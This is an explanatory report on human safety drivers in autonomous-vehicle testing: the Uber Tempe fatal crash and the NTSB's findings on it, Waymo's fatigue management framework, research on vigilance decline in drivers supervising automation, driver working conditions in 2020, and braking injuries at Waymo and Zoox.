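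Responsibility passed to Vasquez 1.2 seconds before impact, without any signal. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* describes an alert at the start of the one-second delay that followed, but the NTSB's timeline puts it at the end, 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for anyone to avoid the crash.

About 19 minutes before the crash, on the same drive, the car warned Vasquez that the automation was switching off, and she took control three seconds later. Phone records show that her account was already streaming a television show. She could still respond to an audible alert, but she needed more warning than the car gave her before it hit Herzberg.

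Volvo had built a collision warning and automatic braking into the car, but Uber had them turned off whenever its own system was driving because it was worried about radar interference and conflicting brake commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. Its system warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and began braking at 1.4 seconds. Even when the driver did nothing, the car avoided her in 17 of the variations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but a separate track test in Britain also found that the standard car could avoid a dummy or slow down considerably before hitting it.

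An attentive human driver could probably have prevented the crash too. The car left a curve 3.9 seconds before impact, with Herzberg in clear view under the streetlights, and needed about 2.1 seconds to stop under full braking. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver could have stopped in time by braking within 1.9 seconds of leaving the curve. Because the driver might have seen her earlier, the NTSB estimated that they would have had two to four seconds to notice her and react.

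This estimate may be slightly generous. Uber expected operators to intervene only when a collision was imminent, so an attentive operator might have spent part of those two seconds waiting for the car to brake. Vasquez told investigators that the cars were usually too sensitive to pedestrians and always reacted in some way, according to Business Insider India's *Newly released documents show the grueling life of an Uber self-driving car-tester* (2019). But even a late takeover would probably have made the impact less severe.

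### Were the long hours to blame?

There is only weak evidence that the ten-and-a-half-hour night shift contributed to the crash. The NTSB found no evidence of fatigue. Vasquez had arrived at work about two and a half hours before the crash and had been driving for only about 45 minutes. The car had been in automated mode for the last 19 minutes without a break. Vasquez had not worked from March 14 to March 16, although she had called in sick with a headache on the 16th. She then had the chance to sleep for more than 12 hours before her March 17 shift and for seven hours after it.

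She may still have been somewhat tired. According to Business Insider India, she went to sleep at 5 a.m. on the day of the crash, left around noon to visit family in Tucson, 109 miles away, and was back in time to start work at 7:30 p.m. IEEE Spectrum reports that she yawned occasionally in the cabin video. The NTSB's conclusion rests on interviews, phone records and witness accounts, which could miss mild sleepiness.

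The timing of the television show is stronger evidence against fatigue as the main cause. The streaming began at 9:16 p.m., a few minutes before the car reached a public road. About 15 minutes before the drive, Vasquez had moved a phone from her backpack to the bottom of the center console. Her distraction therefore began before she had monitored the car at all that evening, so neither the vigilance decrement nor passive fatigue from the drive can explain it.

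Long shifts could have contributed indirectly, because someone who expects to drive the same loop all night might bring something to watch. But no statement from Vasquez supports this explanation, since she told investigators she was looking at the car's tablet. A dull six-hour shift could also give an operator the same reason to bring something.

The number of uneventful drives Vasquez had completed is more relevant than the number of hours she had worked that night. The NTSB called her prolonged distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency", and in *Death By Uber 1*, Marc Green emphasizes the 72 routine laps that preceded the crash. Nobody can confirm what Vasquez was thinking, though. People also watch television at work simply because they don't expect to be caught, and supervision in Tempe was so light that this explanation is just as plausible. Either way, company and oversight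 in the car would have helped more than a shorter shift.

### Probable cause and contributing causes

The NTSB, which listed contributing factors separately, found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the automated driving system because her personal phone distracted her throughout the trip. She spent 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads, nearly 11 of 31.5 minutes, looking down toward the console. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds, on the same stretch of road where the crash happened about 23 minutes later. In the last three minutes, she looked down 23 times.

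Three of the contributing factors concerned Uber: it assessed safety risks inadequately, oversaw its operators ineffectively, and lacked adequate measures against automation complacency. The NTSB traced all three to a poor safety culture. The company's self-driving unit had no safety plan and no dedicated safety manager for its road tests. The head of operations, who had no experience in safety management, also filled that role. Robbie Miller, an Uber manager, had warned colleagues about safety in an email days before the crash. The remaining factors were that Herzberg crossed away from a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and that Arizona did not oversee testing sufficiently.

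Uber failed to supervise its operators closely. Every car had a camera facing the driver, and Uber said that managers checked the video at random. It could not document how often they did so, and it admitted that the checks were infrequent and usually followed a report. Between April 2017 and February 2018, these checks caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule. Uber's written policy called for dismissal, but the company dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. Finding that many violators with infrequent checks suggests that the problem went well beyond one operator.

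The NTSB found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's video before the crash. She had no disciplinary record, and Uber gave her a performance award for the last quarter of 2017 based on professionalism, collaboration and initiative, none of which measured whether she watched the road. It is unknown whether she often looked at her phone as much as she did on March 18, but if she did, a manager would probably have noticed within a few minutes of opening the recording.

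In an attached statement, Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, accused Uber's management of complacency too. He argued that the company decided it no longer needed an observer in the car because the tests had been going well. A manager's complacency affects the whole fleet. The longer testing went on uneventfully, the less necessary it seemed for managers to pay for a second operator and for operators to watch the road.

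### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash, and Arizona's governor suspended its permission to test a week later. Uber closed the Tempe site in May 2018 and laid off the staff there, including operators who had nothing to do with the crash.

When Uber resumed testing on December 20, 2018, it limited the cars to a one-mile loop near its Pittsburgh headquarters and a top speed of 25 mph. Each car again carried two operators, now called mission specialists. The one in the driver's seat only had to monitor the road and take over when necessary. The other took notes and acted as a second monitor. If the driver looked away for several seconds, a new driver monitoring system sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor, who reviewed the video.

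Uber also limited each person to four hours in the driver's seat per shift, down from ten, with a mandatory break after two. It introduced a fatigue policy, at least 30 hours of training and evaluation, medical examinations and regular drug tests. Any employee could now raise a safety concern and ask for testing to stop. The people who assessed risk worked in a new, independent safety department and no longer reported to the teams that developed and tested the software and needed test miles.

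The company also kept Volvo's emergency braking on, removed the one-second delay and changed the software to account for jaywalkers. In Uber's own simulation, the revised software would have started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. Uber made all these changes at once and resumed testing on a much shorter and slower route, so its later record cannot be used to measure how much difference the second operator or the shorter hours made.

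The NTSB said these measures began to address the problems. It recommended that Uber finish building a safety management system, a formal process for finding and controlling risks across the company. Uber expected this to take four or five years. The NTSB also made recommendations to federal and state authorities. Its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, urged other developers to adopt such a system without waiting for a fatal crash of their own, according to Transport Topics' *NTSB Calls Uber's Fatal Crash a Lesson for All Automated Vehicle Testing*.

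### The prosecution of Rafaela Vasquez

Prosecutors declined to charge Uber but charged Vasquez with negligent homicide on September 15, 2020, two and a half years after the crash. On July 28, 2023, she pleaded guilty to endangerment, an undesignated felony that a court could reclassify as a misdemeanor if she completed her probation. A judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reported that her lawyers had asked for six months of unsupervised probation.

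At the sentencing, the two sides still disagreed about what she had been looking at. The defense said the television show was playing on her personal phone on the passenger seat while she read a messaging program for Uber employees on a work phone on her knee. If so, the distraction came at least partly from her job. But she had told the NTSB that her personal phone was in her purse, the work phone was on the passenger seat, and she was using the car's tablet. Data from the tablet contradicted the last claim. Her changing account makes the defense's version hard to rely on, though the cabin camera did not show the phone's screen.

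The main argument for holding Vasquez responsible is that she broke a simple and important rule for the whole trip. Uber had covered the phone ban in her training and put up posters about it near the drivers' lounge. A prosecutor told the judge that she had "one job and one job only". Both former operators who first spoke to CityLab agreed that she bore much of the blame. Their view carries some weight because they were otherwise highly critical of Uber, and one of them had lost his job for the same offense. A driver who killed someone while streaming a show in an ordinary car could also expect prosecution, and Vasquez had more reason to pay attention because she knew the test car's software was unfinished.

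*Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article in the Arizona State Law Journal, raises the question of whether anyone could reasonably respond instantly in such a situation. This is a good objection to the car's late alert but a weaker defense of Vasquez, because her job was to watch the road continuously, and doing so would have given her seconds to react.

The better argument against placing all the criminal blame on her concerns decisions that only Uber could make. It removed the second operator, turned off Volvo's emergency braking, restricted its own, and seldom looked at the cabin video. It also knew that operators used their phones. Her lawyer told the court that with nobody else in the car, a crash was bound to happen eventually. *NTSB report on deadly automated vehicle crash slams Uber for safety lack* (2019), an article in the trade magazine ISHN, concluded that the NTSB put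 most of the blame on Uber. However, the NTSB does not determine legal liability, and bad management is not automatically a crime.

Green objects that Vasquez faced charges while Uber escaped all liability. Uber did settle quickly with Herzberg's family, and it lost its Arizona test program, but no court decided whether its staffing and supervision were criminally negligent.

In a similar case, Kevin Aziz Riad received probation after his privately operated Tesla ran a red light while on Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, and killed two people in California in 2019. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor, agreed with two arguments in the case, that people should answer for failing to control a two-ton vehicle and that there was no evidence Aziz Riad meant to kill anyone. TRT World's *While Tesla driver's case ends, autopilot's ethical questions persist* reported that Walker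 Smith also thought one could argue that Tesla's engineers should expect drivers to trust such systems too much.

That argument applies more strongly to Uber, because Tesla only sold a car to the public, whereas Uber hired Vasquez, trained her, decided how many operators rode in the car and had a camera pointed at her face. Her conviction is easier to defend than the lack of any criminal case against Uber. Prosecuting an operator may persuade others to put their phones away, but it gives a company little reason to pay for a second operator or check the video.

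## Waymo's fatigue programme and the experiments on attention over time

Five years before the Tempe crash, Google had video of employees failing to supervise its self-driving cars. In 2012 and 2013, its self-driving car project, which later became Waymo, let employees who had not worked on the technology try it on freeways. The system drove the car within its lane, and the employee had to watch it continuously and take over when necessary. The employees had two hours of training on what the system could and could not do, and knew the company was monitoring them.

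Participants still napped, put on makeup and used their phones at up to 56 mph, according to Arab News' *Google ditched autopilot driving feature after test user napped behind wheel* (2017). Favaro and colleagues, who wrote Waymo's later fatigue plan, say some slept for extended periods. By the end, every participant had clearly been inattentive at least once.

Incautious behavior occurred in 66% of sessions over 30 minutes, but in only 11% of those under 15 minutes. Longer drives leave more time for a lapse, which explains part of the gap. But if the short sessions averaged ten minutes and the risk per minute stayed constant, a session would have to last about an hour and a half to carry a 66% chance of a lapse. Unless the long sessions were typically that long, people probably got more careless as the drive went on. Favaro and colleagues do not give the number of employees or sessions,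 so it is hard to say how precise these percentages are.

John Krafcik, who became chief executive in 2015, called the footage "pretty scary" and said that drivers found it hard to take over because they had lost track of what was happening around them, CleanTechnica reported. A couple of days after one employee fell asleep, the company decided to work only on cars that would not need a human to step in.

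That decision removed the human supervisor from the product but not from the tests. Waymo's safety drivers still do roughly the job that Google's employees failed at, although they have more training and can lose their livelihood if they do it badly.

### Asleep on the freeway

In June 2018, three months after the Tempe crash, a Waymo minivan hit the median of a freeway in Mountain View, California. Quartz's *Waymo's self-driving car crashed because its human driver fell asleep*, which relied on reporting by the technology site The Information, says the only safety driver had apparently dozed off after about an hour on the road. The driver touched the gas pedal, which switched off the automated driving system, and then slept through a bell and a second audio alert. Nobody was hurt, and the driver woke up and drove back to the office.

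The claim that the driver was asleep comes from unnamed people familiar with the crash. Waymo told California regulators that the driver had disengaged the system and let the car drift out of its lane, according to Jalopnik's *Google's Waymo Self-Driving Car Crashed After Driver Dozed Off Back In June*. This is consistent with the claim. Waymo said in a statement that it was constantly improving its practices, including those for driver attentiveness. It also began putting two safety drivers in each car on night shifts, which suggests that it took the risk of drivers falling asleep seriously.

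At a company meeting about the crash, someone asked whether drivers were spending too long on the road and was told that they could take a break whenever they needed one. Waymo also said it did not judge individual drivers on their average mileage. Jalopnik pointed out that contract workers might still hesitate to stop. The driver in the crash no longer works for Waymo.

An hour is not a long stint by industry standards. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium later set a baseline of a break every two hours, which would have allowed this driver to continue for another hour. We do not know how long the driver had slept the night before or how far into the shift the crash happened, so we cannot tell whether monotony or lack of sleep was the main cause.

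### Waymo's fatigue framework

Waymo published its Fatigue Risk Management Framework in 2022, which contains twenty practices for use before, during and after a drive. The table describes the main ones.

| Practice | What it measures | When it applies | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual shift changes | Nothing directly; it protects sleep | Start times have to change | Shifts start later in steps, such as two hours a day, with extra time off before a move to an earlier shift |
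| Additional breaks | Nothing directly; it interrupts monotony | The driver asks, or staff or software see signs of fatigue | The driver stops and may exercise or talk to someone |
| Driver monitoring system | Eye closure, eye movement and head movement | It detects fatigue or distraction | A tone, a vibrating seat and a flashing light; staff may receive live video |
| Observer ratings | Drowsiness on a five-level scale | The camera flags a driver, or a periodic check is due | A supervisor contacts a driver with a high rating |
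| Interactive in-car task | Whether the driver responds correctly and in time | The driver has had little interaction with the car for a certain time or distance | One miss can lead to another task, and a second to a call, a video check or an alert |
| Secondary alert | Whether the driver has noticed a switch to manual control | The driver's inputs suggest that the switch was accidental or unnoticed | A further alert, then a message to support staff if the driver does not respond |
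| Periodic survey | The driver's own rating of sleepiness over the past five minutes, from 1 to 9 | The driver starts or resumes supervising | At 6 or above, the driver should consider a break and then repeats the survey |

Favaro and colleagues present these as recommendations, and many are worded as things an employer "may" do. Waymo's contractor decides the drivers' shifts, breaks and discipline. The framework is therefore good evidence of what Waymo thinks should happen but weaker evidence of what happens on an ordinary night shift.

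The observer ratings are the most carefully designed part of the programme. When the camera flags a driver, several trained people rate the video independently. They also check all drivers periodically, and they cannot tell which videos the software has flagged, so the flags do not influence their ratings. If one person gives a high rating during a periodic check, a supervisor acts immediately while others review the rating. Such a system would have been a great improvement on Uber's, where managers seldom watched the cabin camera recordings.

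Even so, the scale's most obvious signs appear late. A "very drowsy" driver may close their eyes for two seconds or more, and an "extremely drowsy" one for over four seconds, long enough for a car at 45 mph to travel 264 feet. Raters therefore need to act on subtler signs, such as slower blinking, face rubbing or a fixed stare, which are easier to confuse with ordinary behavior.

The in-car task is meant to keep drivers engaged as well as test them. For example, a driver might hear a question about current driving conditions and answer by pressing a button on the steering wheel. The software varies the timing of these requests so that experienced drivers cannot anticipate them, and it can send them more often if a driver has recently been slow or made mistakes. Drivers can ignore any request that would interfere with safety.

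The secondary alert addresses the sequence of events in the 2018 crash. Favaro and colleagues give the example of a driver who accidentally taps the accelerator after hitting a pothole and does not realize the car is now in manual mode. The software considers the car's speed, whether the driver used a button or a pedal, and what they did before and after the switch. In an emergency it can skip the extra alert to avoid distracting a driver who has deliberately taken over. But the driver in 2018 reportedly slept through two warnings, and support staff could hardly have called in time to keep the car off the median, so catching drowsiness earlier would have been more useful.

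Waymo also explains why it does not rely on a second safety driver to notice fatigue. A colleague in the passenger seat cannot see the driver's face properly and may be busy with other work. In listening sessions, drivers said they took pride in not looking tired and were reluctant to report someone they felt close to. Some timed their breaks to suit their partner. Drivers also tended to assume that everything was fine until their partner said otherwise. These are good reasons not to depend on a partner to notice drowsiness, but a partner can still spot hazards on the road, such as a cyclist, and see whether the driver is holding a phone.

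The framework mainly covers unintended lapses such as drowsiness, which Favaro and colleagues distinguish from deliberate behavior like much of what Google filmed in 2012 and 2013. Streaming a television show, as Vasquez apparently did, is a secondary concern, although they also ban personal phones and suggest that raters flag their use.

### Admitting to being tired

A rating of 6 in the survey means "some signs of sleepiness". If the survey after the break shows no improvement, the supervisor can offer support or move the driver to work off the road. In serious cases, someone can collect the driver and the car.

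Waymo says that employers should not use survey answers to measure performance, because this would give drivers a reason to exaggerate their alertness. This is sensible, but the protection is incomplete. If fatigue recurs, the employer can review the driver's schedule or provide more training, and if that does not help, it can restrict or suspend their permission to operate the cars. Waymo also says that fatigue during a drive may indicate that the driver did not prepare properly. Someone who regularly sleeps badly before an early shift therefore still has a reason to understate their sleepiness by answering 5 rather than 6.

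A company cannot avoid this problem entirely, since it would be irresponsible to keep assigning a persistently sleepy person to a test car. But it can reduce what drivers lose by being honest if it pays the same wage for alternative work and changes the schedule before questioning the driver's habits. The framework recommends alternative work but does not promise equal pay, and it does not set a maximum shift length or time at the wheel.

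Favaro and colleagues give no figures for how much any of these practices reduces fatigue, missed hazards or crashes. They cite earlier research in which interactive tasks improved drivers' performance and mental state, but they acknowledge that the benefit is short-lived and that most of the research concerns tasks other than supervising advanced automation. Combining several imperfect measures is reasonable given these limits, but Waymo's evidence does not show which ones are worth keeping.

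### Forty minutes in a simulator

The best-known experiments on this kind of supervision are by the psychologists Eric Greenlee, Patricia DeLucia and David Newton. In *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (2018), they tested whether people supervising an automated car get worse at noticing hazards over time. Twenty-two young adults sat in a simulator for 40 minutes while the car drove itself. They had to press a button whenever a vehicle at an intersection had stopped dangerously close to their path, a hazard the automation could not detect.

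The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's *Will automated vehicles take the stress out of driving* (2018) reports that participants detected 30% fewer hazards at the end of the experiment than at the beginning. They also reacted more slowly and found the work difficult and stressful, which suggests that monitoring can be demanding even when the person appears to be doing nothing.

A second experiment used 60 licensed drivers. Their accuracy fell by 7% to 21% over 40 minutes, according to Rice University's *Warning automated cars and their operators fail to detect dangers* (2019). Even in the first ten minutes, drivers detected at most about 88% of the hazards. Most of the decline came between the first and second ten-minute periods, and there was no clear drop after that.

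The drivers also raised fewer false alarms over time, so they had partly become less willing to press the button. But the researchers separately calculated how well they could tell dangerous vehicles from safe ones, and that ability declined too.

The researchers also used this second experiment to test two theories of why attention fails. The underload theory is that people have too little to do and their minds wander, while the overload theory is that continuous watching uses up mental resources faster than they recover. They made the task harder by showing vehicles more often and, for some participants, making it unpredictable which side of the road the vehicles would appear on. Both changes led to more misses, which favors the overload theory.

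The distinction matters for Waymo's in-car task because an occasional question might help an underloaded driver but would give an overloaded one more to deal with. Waymo asks questions mainly when the driver has had little to do, on the theory that people perform best with a moderate workload. The experiment does not refute this theory. Even its easier version showed a stopped vehicle every four seconds, so it provides little evidence about an empty road at night. The harder versions also did not produce a significantly steeper decline over time, although the overload theory would predict one.

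Long drives are tiring in ordinary cars too, but automation seems to make the problem worse. Greenlee, Delucia and Newton (2024) compared the two directly in *Driver Vigilance Decrement is More Severe During Automated Driving than Manual Driving* and found that vigilance declined more when the car was driving itself. According to Visual Expert, a human factors website, studies almost universally find that supervisors also react more slowly the longer the car has been driving itself.

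### Would a break or a second observer help more?

To estimate roughly how much different arrangements might help, suppose that 100 hazards are spread evenly over a stint and that the automated driving system misses all of them. During the first ten minutes, the safety driver detects 88 out of every 100 hazards, the best rate in the 2019 experiment. Detection then falls by 21%, the largest decline in that experiment, to about 70 out of 100, and stays there until a break, which restores the driver completely.

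Suppose the second observer is as good as the driver at detecting hazards, their misses are independent of the driver's, and they can always warn the driver in time.

| Arrangement | Hazards missed per 100 |
|---|---|
| One driver, first ten minutes | 12 |
| One driver, after the first ten minutes | 30 |
| One driver, average over a two-hour stint | 29 |
| One driver, average over a one-hour stint | 27 |
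| One driver, average over a 20-minute stint | 21 |
| Two people, two-hour stint, both always watching the road | 9 |
| Two people, two-hour stint, the second watching half the time | 19 |

Halving the stint from two hours to one barely reduces misses, because the driver's attention is weaker for most of either stint. Changing drivers every 20 minutes would help more but would be hard to organize. Adding a second person reduces misses much further, even if that person spends half the time on a laptop.

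These numbers are useful for comparing arrangements but do not predict real miss rates. The calculation combines the best starting rate with the largest decline, and the two may not have occurred in the same group of participants. After the first ten minutes, the driver would miss 18 hazards per 100 with a 7% decline and 38 with the 30% decline from the 2018 experiment.

The weakest assumption in the calculation on breaks is that performance stays level after ten minutes. The experiment lasted only 40 minutes, so it did not measure performance in the second hour. If attention keeps falling, as Google's trials suggest it might, shorter stints would help more than the table indicates. Breaks also relieve sleepiness and physical discomfort, which the calculation leaves out.

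The assumption about the second observer is probably too optimistic. Two people are likely to miss some of the same hazards, such as a pedestrian hidden behind a van, and each may rely on the other. A spoken warning also takes time. But the second person's advantage is large enough to remain under considerably more pessimistic assumptions. If a company can make only one change, and its drivers already stop every hour or two, adding a second observer is probably a better choice than slightly shortening stints.

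### A two-minute conversation

Cockram, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Small Talk, Big Impact*, tested an alternative to a human companion. They put 40 people in a self-driving Renault on a closed track in Australia, with a trained safety driver beside them. The participants first watched videos for about half an hour during a more eventful drive, with three requests to take over. They then had nothing to do for seven dull laps of about three minutes each.

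Near the end of these laps, a voice assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4 talked to 25 participants for two minutes. It asked what they could see and whether they had noticed any wildlife. The other 15 continued in silence. Participants rated their sleepiness before the drive, before the conversation and after it, on the same nine-point scale Waymo uses in its surveys.

The two groups did not differ significantly in sleepiness before the conversation. Afterward, the people who had talked to the assistant were significantly less sleepy than those who had not. They were more alert than just before the conversation, while the silent group ended significantly sleepier than at the start of the drive. Video showed fewer restless movements during and after the conversation, although some yawning and slow blinking continued.

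This supports the idea that a brief interaction can wake someone up, but not that they will notice more hazards. The researchers collected the final ratings about a minute after the conversation ended, so the benefit may have faded soon afterward. Participants also knew that the study was about a conversational assistant, which could have influenced their ratings. Average sleepiness across both groups before the conversation was 4.29, well below the level of 6 at which Waymo suggests a break, so the study provides little evidence about people who are struggling to stay awake.

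One participant instinctively touched the steering wheel when the voice began, thinking it might be a takeover request. Others felt that the conversation made it harder to focus on the road. These drawbacks are more serious for a safety driver, who has to watch the road all the time, than for someone in a car that is supposed to give a warning before it needs help.

Cockram and colleagues also describe an earlier simulator study in which a recorded voice spoke to drivers every three minutes. Those drivers were 39% more likely to complete a takeover successfully. Takeover success is more relevant to safety than a sleepiness rating, although both results came from simulators. In another study they cite, a co-driver and a trivia game each delayed the onset of fatigue. Sitting alone for hours may therefore be a safety problem as well as an unpleasant way to work.

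### From the simulator to city streets

Safety drivers differ from the people in these experiments in ways that could make them perform better or worse. The participants in the 2019 study were mostly students, with an average age of just under 20. They drove along a straight road in fog and had to judge whether the front end of each stopped vehicle stuck out a little over a foot into their lane. Each vehicle was visible for about a third of a second. A trained driver on a city street usually has much longer to see a hazard and can use movement and context to predict it. This may partly explain why the drivers interviewed in China said their attention held up.

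Other differences make the laboratory task easier than a safety driver's job. The experiments lasted 40 minutes, which is a small part of a safety driver's working day and too short for participants to develop the automation complacency that can build up over months. In the 2019 study, about one in 19 stopped vehicles was dangerous, so participants saw a danger roughly once a minute or more often, whereas a mature automated driving system might go for hours without needing help. The researchers also took away the participants' phones.

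Training may not protect drivers as much as companies hope. Favaro and colleagues cite aviation research that observed microsleeps, or very brief sleep episodes, even in highly trained airline pilots. They also warn against giving less training to drivers who test more mature software, because those drivers have less to do.

Researchers have not settled how to measure vigilance on real roads. Cabrall and colleagues (2016) found little overlap between the classic laboratory vigilance tasks and those used in driving studies. Simulator and road experiments also differed greatly in their instructions and surroundings. In *Vigilance Decrement During On-Road Partially Automated Driving Across Four Systems*, Biondi, McDonnell and colleagues (2024) still described the accuracy of one common detection task as unproven for partially automated driving on the road, and they tested it in four different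 cars.

Trained safety drivers probably also tend to become less attentive over time, particularly on quiet routes, but the figure of 30% more missed hazards after 40 minutes may not apply to them. The biggest gaps in the evidence concern the conditions that drivers complain about most. Neither the 2018 and 2019 simulator studies nor the Australian trial compared break schedules or tested people on night shifts, and all the Australian sessions took place in daylight.

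Waymo could answer some of these questions. If it uses the framework as described, it has sleepiness ratings, response times and video observations from real shifts, which it could compare by hour of the day and time since the last break. If Waymo published the results, other companies would learn more from them than from another 40-minute simulation with students.

### Smoke and infection in 2020

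Drivers' accounts from 2020, two years before Waymo published the framework, show how hard it can be to follow good advice about health and rest. Tension between Waymo and its drivers had been high since the company signed a contract with Transdev in 2019. Workers said that they lost vacation time, that their health insurance did not improve and that workplace safety problems went unaddressed. One told The Verge that the health plan's benefits were the worst they had ever had in a full-time job.

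In May 2020, Waymo prepared to resume testing in Arizona after a pause for the COVID-19 pandemic. It put one driver in each car to reduce the risk of infection. Andrew Hawkins of The Verge spoke to drivers who thought the return was too early (*As Waymo resumes self-driving tests, backup drivers are still worried*). A California driver said that very few colleagues there had trained to work alone. Waymo replied that most of its drivers were trained and certified to do so. It also promised masks, temperature checks and frequent cleaning, and let people at high risk work from home. It had kept paying its drivers during the shutdown, when some competitors were cutting staff.

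Seven current and former drivers described their working conditions at the two companies in *Waymo and Cruise safety drivers face a bleak choice* (Hawkins, 2020). By September, some drivers were back in cars with a colleague, and wildfire smoke had covered the Bay Area. Opening the windows reduced the risk of catching the virus from the other person but let in the smoke. On September 10, a Waymo driver could barely see the San Francisco skyline from the Bay Bridge, but Transdev still expected dozens of people to come to work. Supervisors ended the shift early at 6:30 p.m., after a full day of driving.

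Transdev had told drivers that they could stay home if they felt unable to work safely because of the air. It would excuse the absence, but they would have to use paid or unpaid time off, and they had about six paid days a year. Waymo said that its cars met California's workplace rules for wildfire smoke, and that drivers could get protective masks and request time off without fear of reprisal. It advised them to close the air vents and keep a window slightly open.

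Later that month, Transdev told drivers that anyone who refused to share a car when the job required it should request a leave of absence and would not qualify for work-from-home pay. One driver called this retaliatory. Waymo said very few of its vehicles needed two people, and it had installed plastic partitions between the seats. It also put Hawkins in touch with drivers who praised the precautions. Two of the drivers he had found on his own were also glad to be back at work.

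The dispute complicates the case for a second observer. Having two people in the car is probably best for supervision, but during a pandemic it exposes both to infection. A company can reduce that risk with partitions, testing and ventilation, or postpone drives that need two people. If it makes reluctant drivers choose between sharing a car and losing pay, both workers may be there unwillingly.

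After drivers complained on the messaging service Slack about returning to work, Cruise blocked them from using it outside working hours. This made it harder for someone with symptoms to contact a supervisor before a shift. Cruise said the restriction was part of a company-wide policy on mobile devices, and it later exempted the drivers. The company grounded its fleet for five days because of the smoke.

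Waymo's own framework lists poor air quality in the cabin as a possible cause of drowsiness, so drivers who complained about the air were also raising a safety issue. These accounts do not show that smoke or fear of infection caused a driver to miss a hazard. Hawkins interviewed only seven people from a workforce of thousands, and 2020 was an exceptional year.

The drivers' reluctance to take time off also matters for the framework, because several of its practices depend on drivers admitting that they are not fit to drive. In 2020, some drivers feared that too many absences would endanger their jobs. If Transdev treated tiredness as it treated smoke, a driver who had slept badly could stay home without breaking a rule, but would lose a day's leave or pay. Drivers would find it much easier to admit they were tired if they could do paid work away from the road.

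## Injuries from hard braking at Waymo and Zoox

A test car can injure its safety driver without hitting anything. In August 2026, the technology news site TechCrunch reviewed injury records that employers filed with the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator. It found at least 24 injuries from sudden braking and swerving in Waymo and Zoox vehicles in 2024 and 2025, according to SlashGear's *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised*.

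Waymo's contractor, Transdev, reported 11 injuries in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix in 2025, which BGR attributes largely to aggressive braking. If those 11 are all part of the 24, at least 13 others happened at Zoox in either year or among Waymo's drivers in 2024. The press summaries do not divide them further, so the total is weak evidence of which company's cars are rougher. Gizmodo's *Waymo, Zoox Vehicles Still Causing Injuries to Test Drivers* lists back pain as well as whiplash and sprains, and notes that some of the Waymo injuries happened at service depots.

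Several drivers missed work, one or possibly two of them for about half a year. SlashGear reports that a Waymo braked so hard after detecting children in its path that the driver took 175 days off. BGR reports that a driver in Phoenix was off work for more than 150 days after an unexplained braking event. These may be the same injury. The difference matters because braking hard for children may be the right response. If so, better software would not have prevented the injury, although a better seat or an earlier, gentler stop might have.

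In a third case, a Waymo unexpectedly began to reverse. The steering wheel turned quickly, caught the driver's hand and bent it until he heard a crack.

### How a false alarm injures a driver

An automated driving system combines data from cameras, radar and lidar (laser ranging) to track objects around the car. The software estimates whether the car will hit any of them and calculates how hard to brake. If it misclassifies a harmless reading as an obstacle, the car may brake hard on an empty road. Zoox drivers said their cars had stopped for debris that did not exist, and BGR reports at least two Waymo injuries that occurred when the car braked for no clear reason.

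A hard stop for a false alarm is probably harder on the body than a justified one. Drivers who brake know that the jolt is coming, and even a passenger can tense up on seeing a child run into the road, but a safety driver looking at a clear road gets no warning. The seatbelt holds the chest back while the head keeps moving forward, which strains the neck.

Developers can reduce false alarms by making the software wait for more evidence before braking, but the car will then brake later for real hazards. Uber accepted that risk in Tempe when it suppressed emergency braking for one second. Braking immediately protects pedestrians better but subjects the safety driver to more hard stops for false alarms.

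Cars also brake abruptly when their equipment fails. Zoox drivers described "nogo" events, in which an internal problem shuts down the whole automated driving system. One employee told TechCrunch that the car then stops very suddenly, even at high speed. An automatic stop does not depend on anyone noticing the failure, but when a trained driver is already at the wheel, a loud alert and a gentler stop might be safer for everyone, including people in the car behind.

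The hand injury involves a more direct conflict between the driver's own safety and good supervision. A safety driver can take over fastest with both hands on the wheel, but the system turns the same wheel with a motor, which can hurt someone whose fingers or thumb are inside the rim when it spins. Drivers could rest their hands in their laps during slow maneuvers, but they would then be slower to take over from a car reversing toward a person. Training in how to hold the wheel would help, as would limits on how fast the software can turn it while a hand is on it.

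### Zoox's repair and the complaints of July 2026

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) had already investigated Zoox's braking. In May 2024 it opened an inquiry into sudden stops that led to rear-end collisions. NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025) concluded that the automated driving system had contributed to four collisions, three of which caused injuries. All four involved a vulnerable road user, a category that includes pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists.

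Zoox recalled the software on 258 vehicles in March 2025 because of unexpected hard braking. According to NHTSA's recall notice, the vehicles could brake hard when, for example, a motorcyclist approached quickly from behind or a cyclist entered a nearby crosswalk. Braking in front of a fast motorcycle is especially dangerous because it makes a collision more likely. Zoox admitted that the software had sometimes reacted too cautiously or wrongly predicted a crash.

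Zoox had installed a corrected version on every affected vehicle in November 2024, before the recall. NHTSA closed its inquiry partly because Zoox's data showed the update had resolved these incidents. But in July 2026, Zoox drivers told TechCrunch that the company's modified Toyota Highlanders were still braking too hard and injuring people. According to SlashGear, the drivers said this could happen at almost any speed.

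Zoox says it fixed the defect covered by the recall. The drivers' complaints may also be accurate, because the update dealt with specific traffic situations, while the complaints were about imaginary debris and system shutdowns. Zoox has also changed its software many times since. FastDOL's *ZOOX*, a profile compiled from federal records, lists four more recalls of its automated driving software between April 2025 and July 2026. Test cars often run versions not yet released to the public, so their drivers may be the first to encounter a new braking fault.

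NHTSA's inquiry was about collisions, so it is weak evidence on whether drivers were safe in the cabin. A hard stop on an empty street can sprain a driver's neck without causing a rear-end crash, and the injury may appear only in the employer's records.

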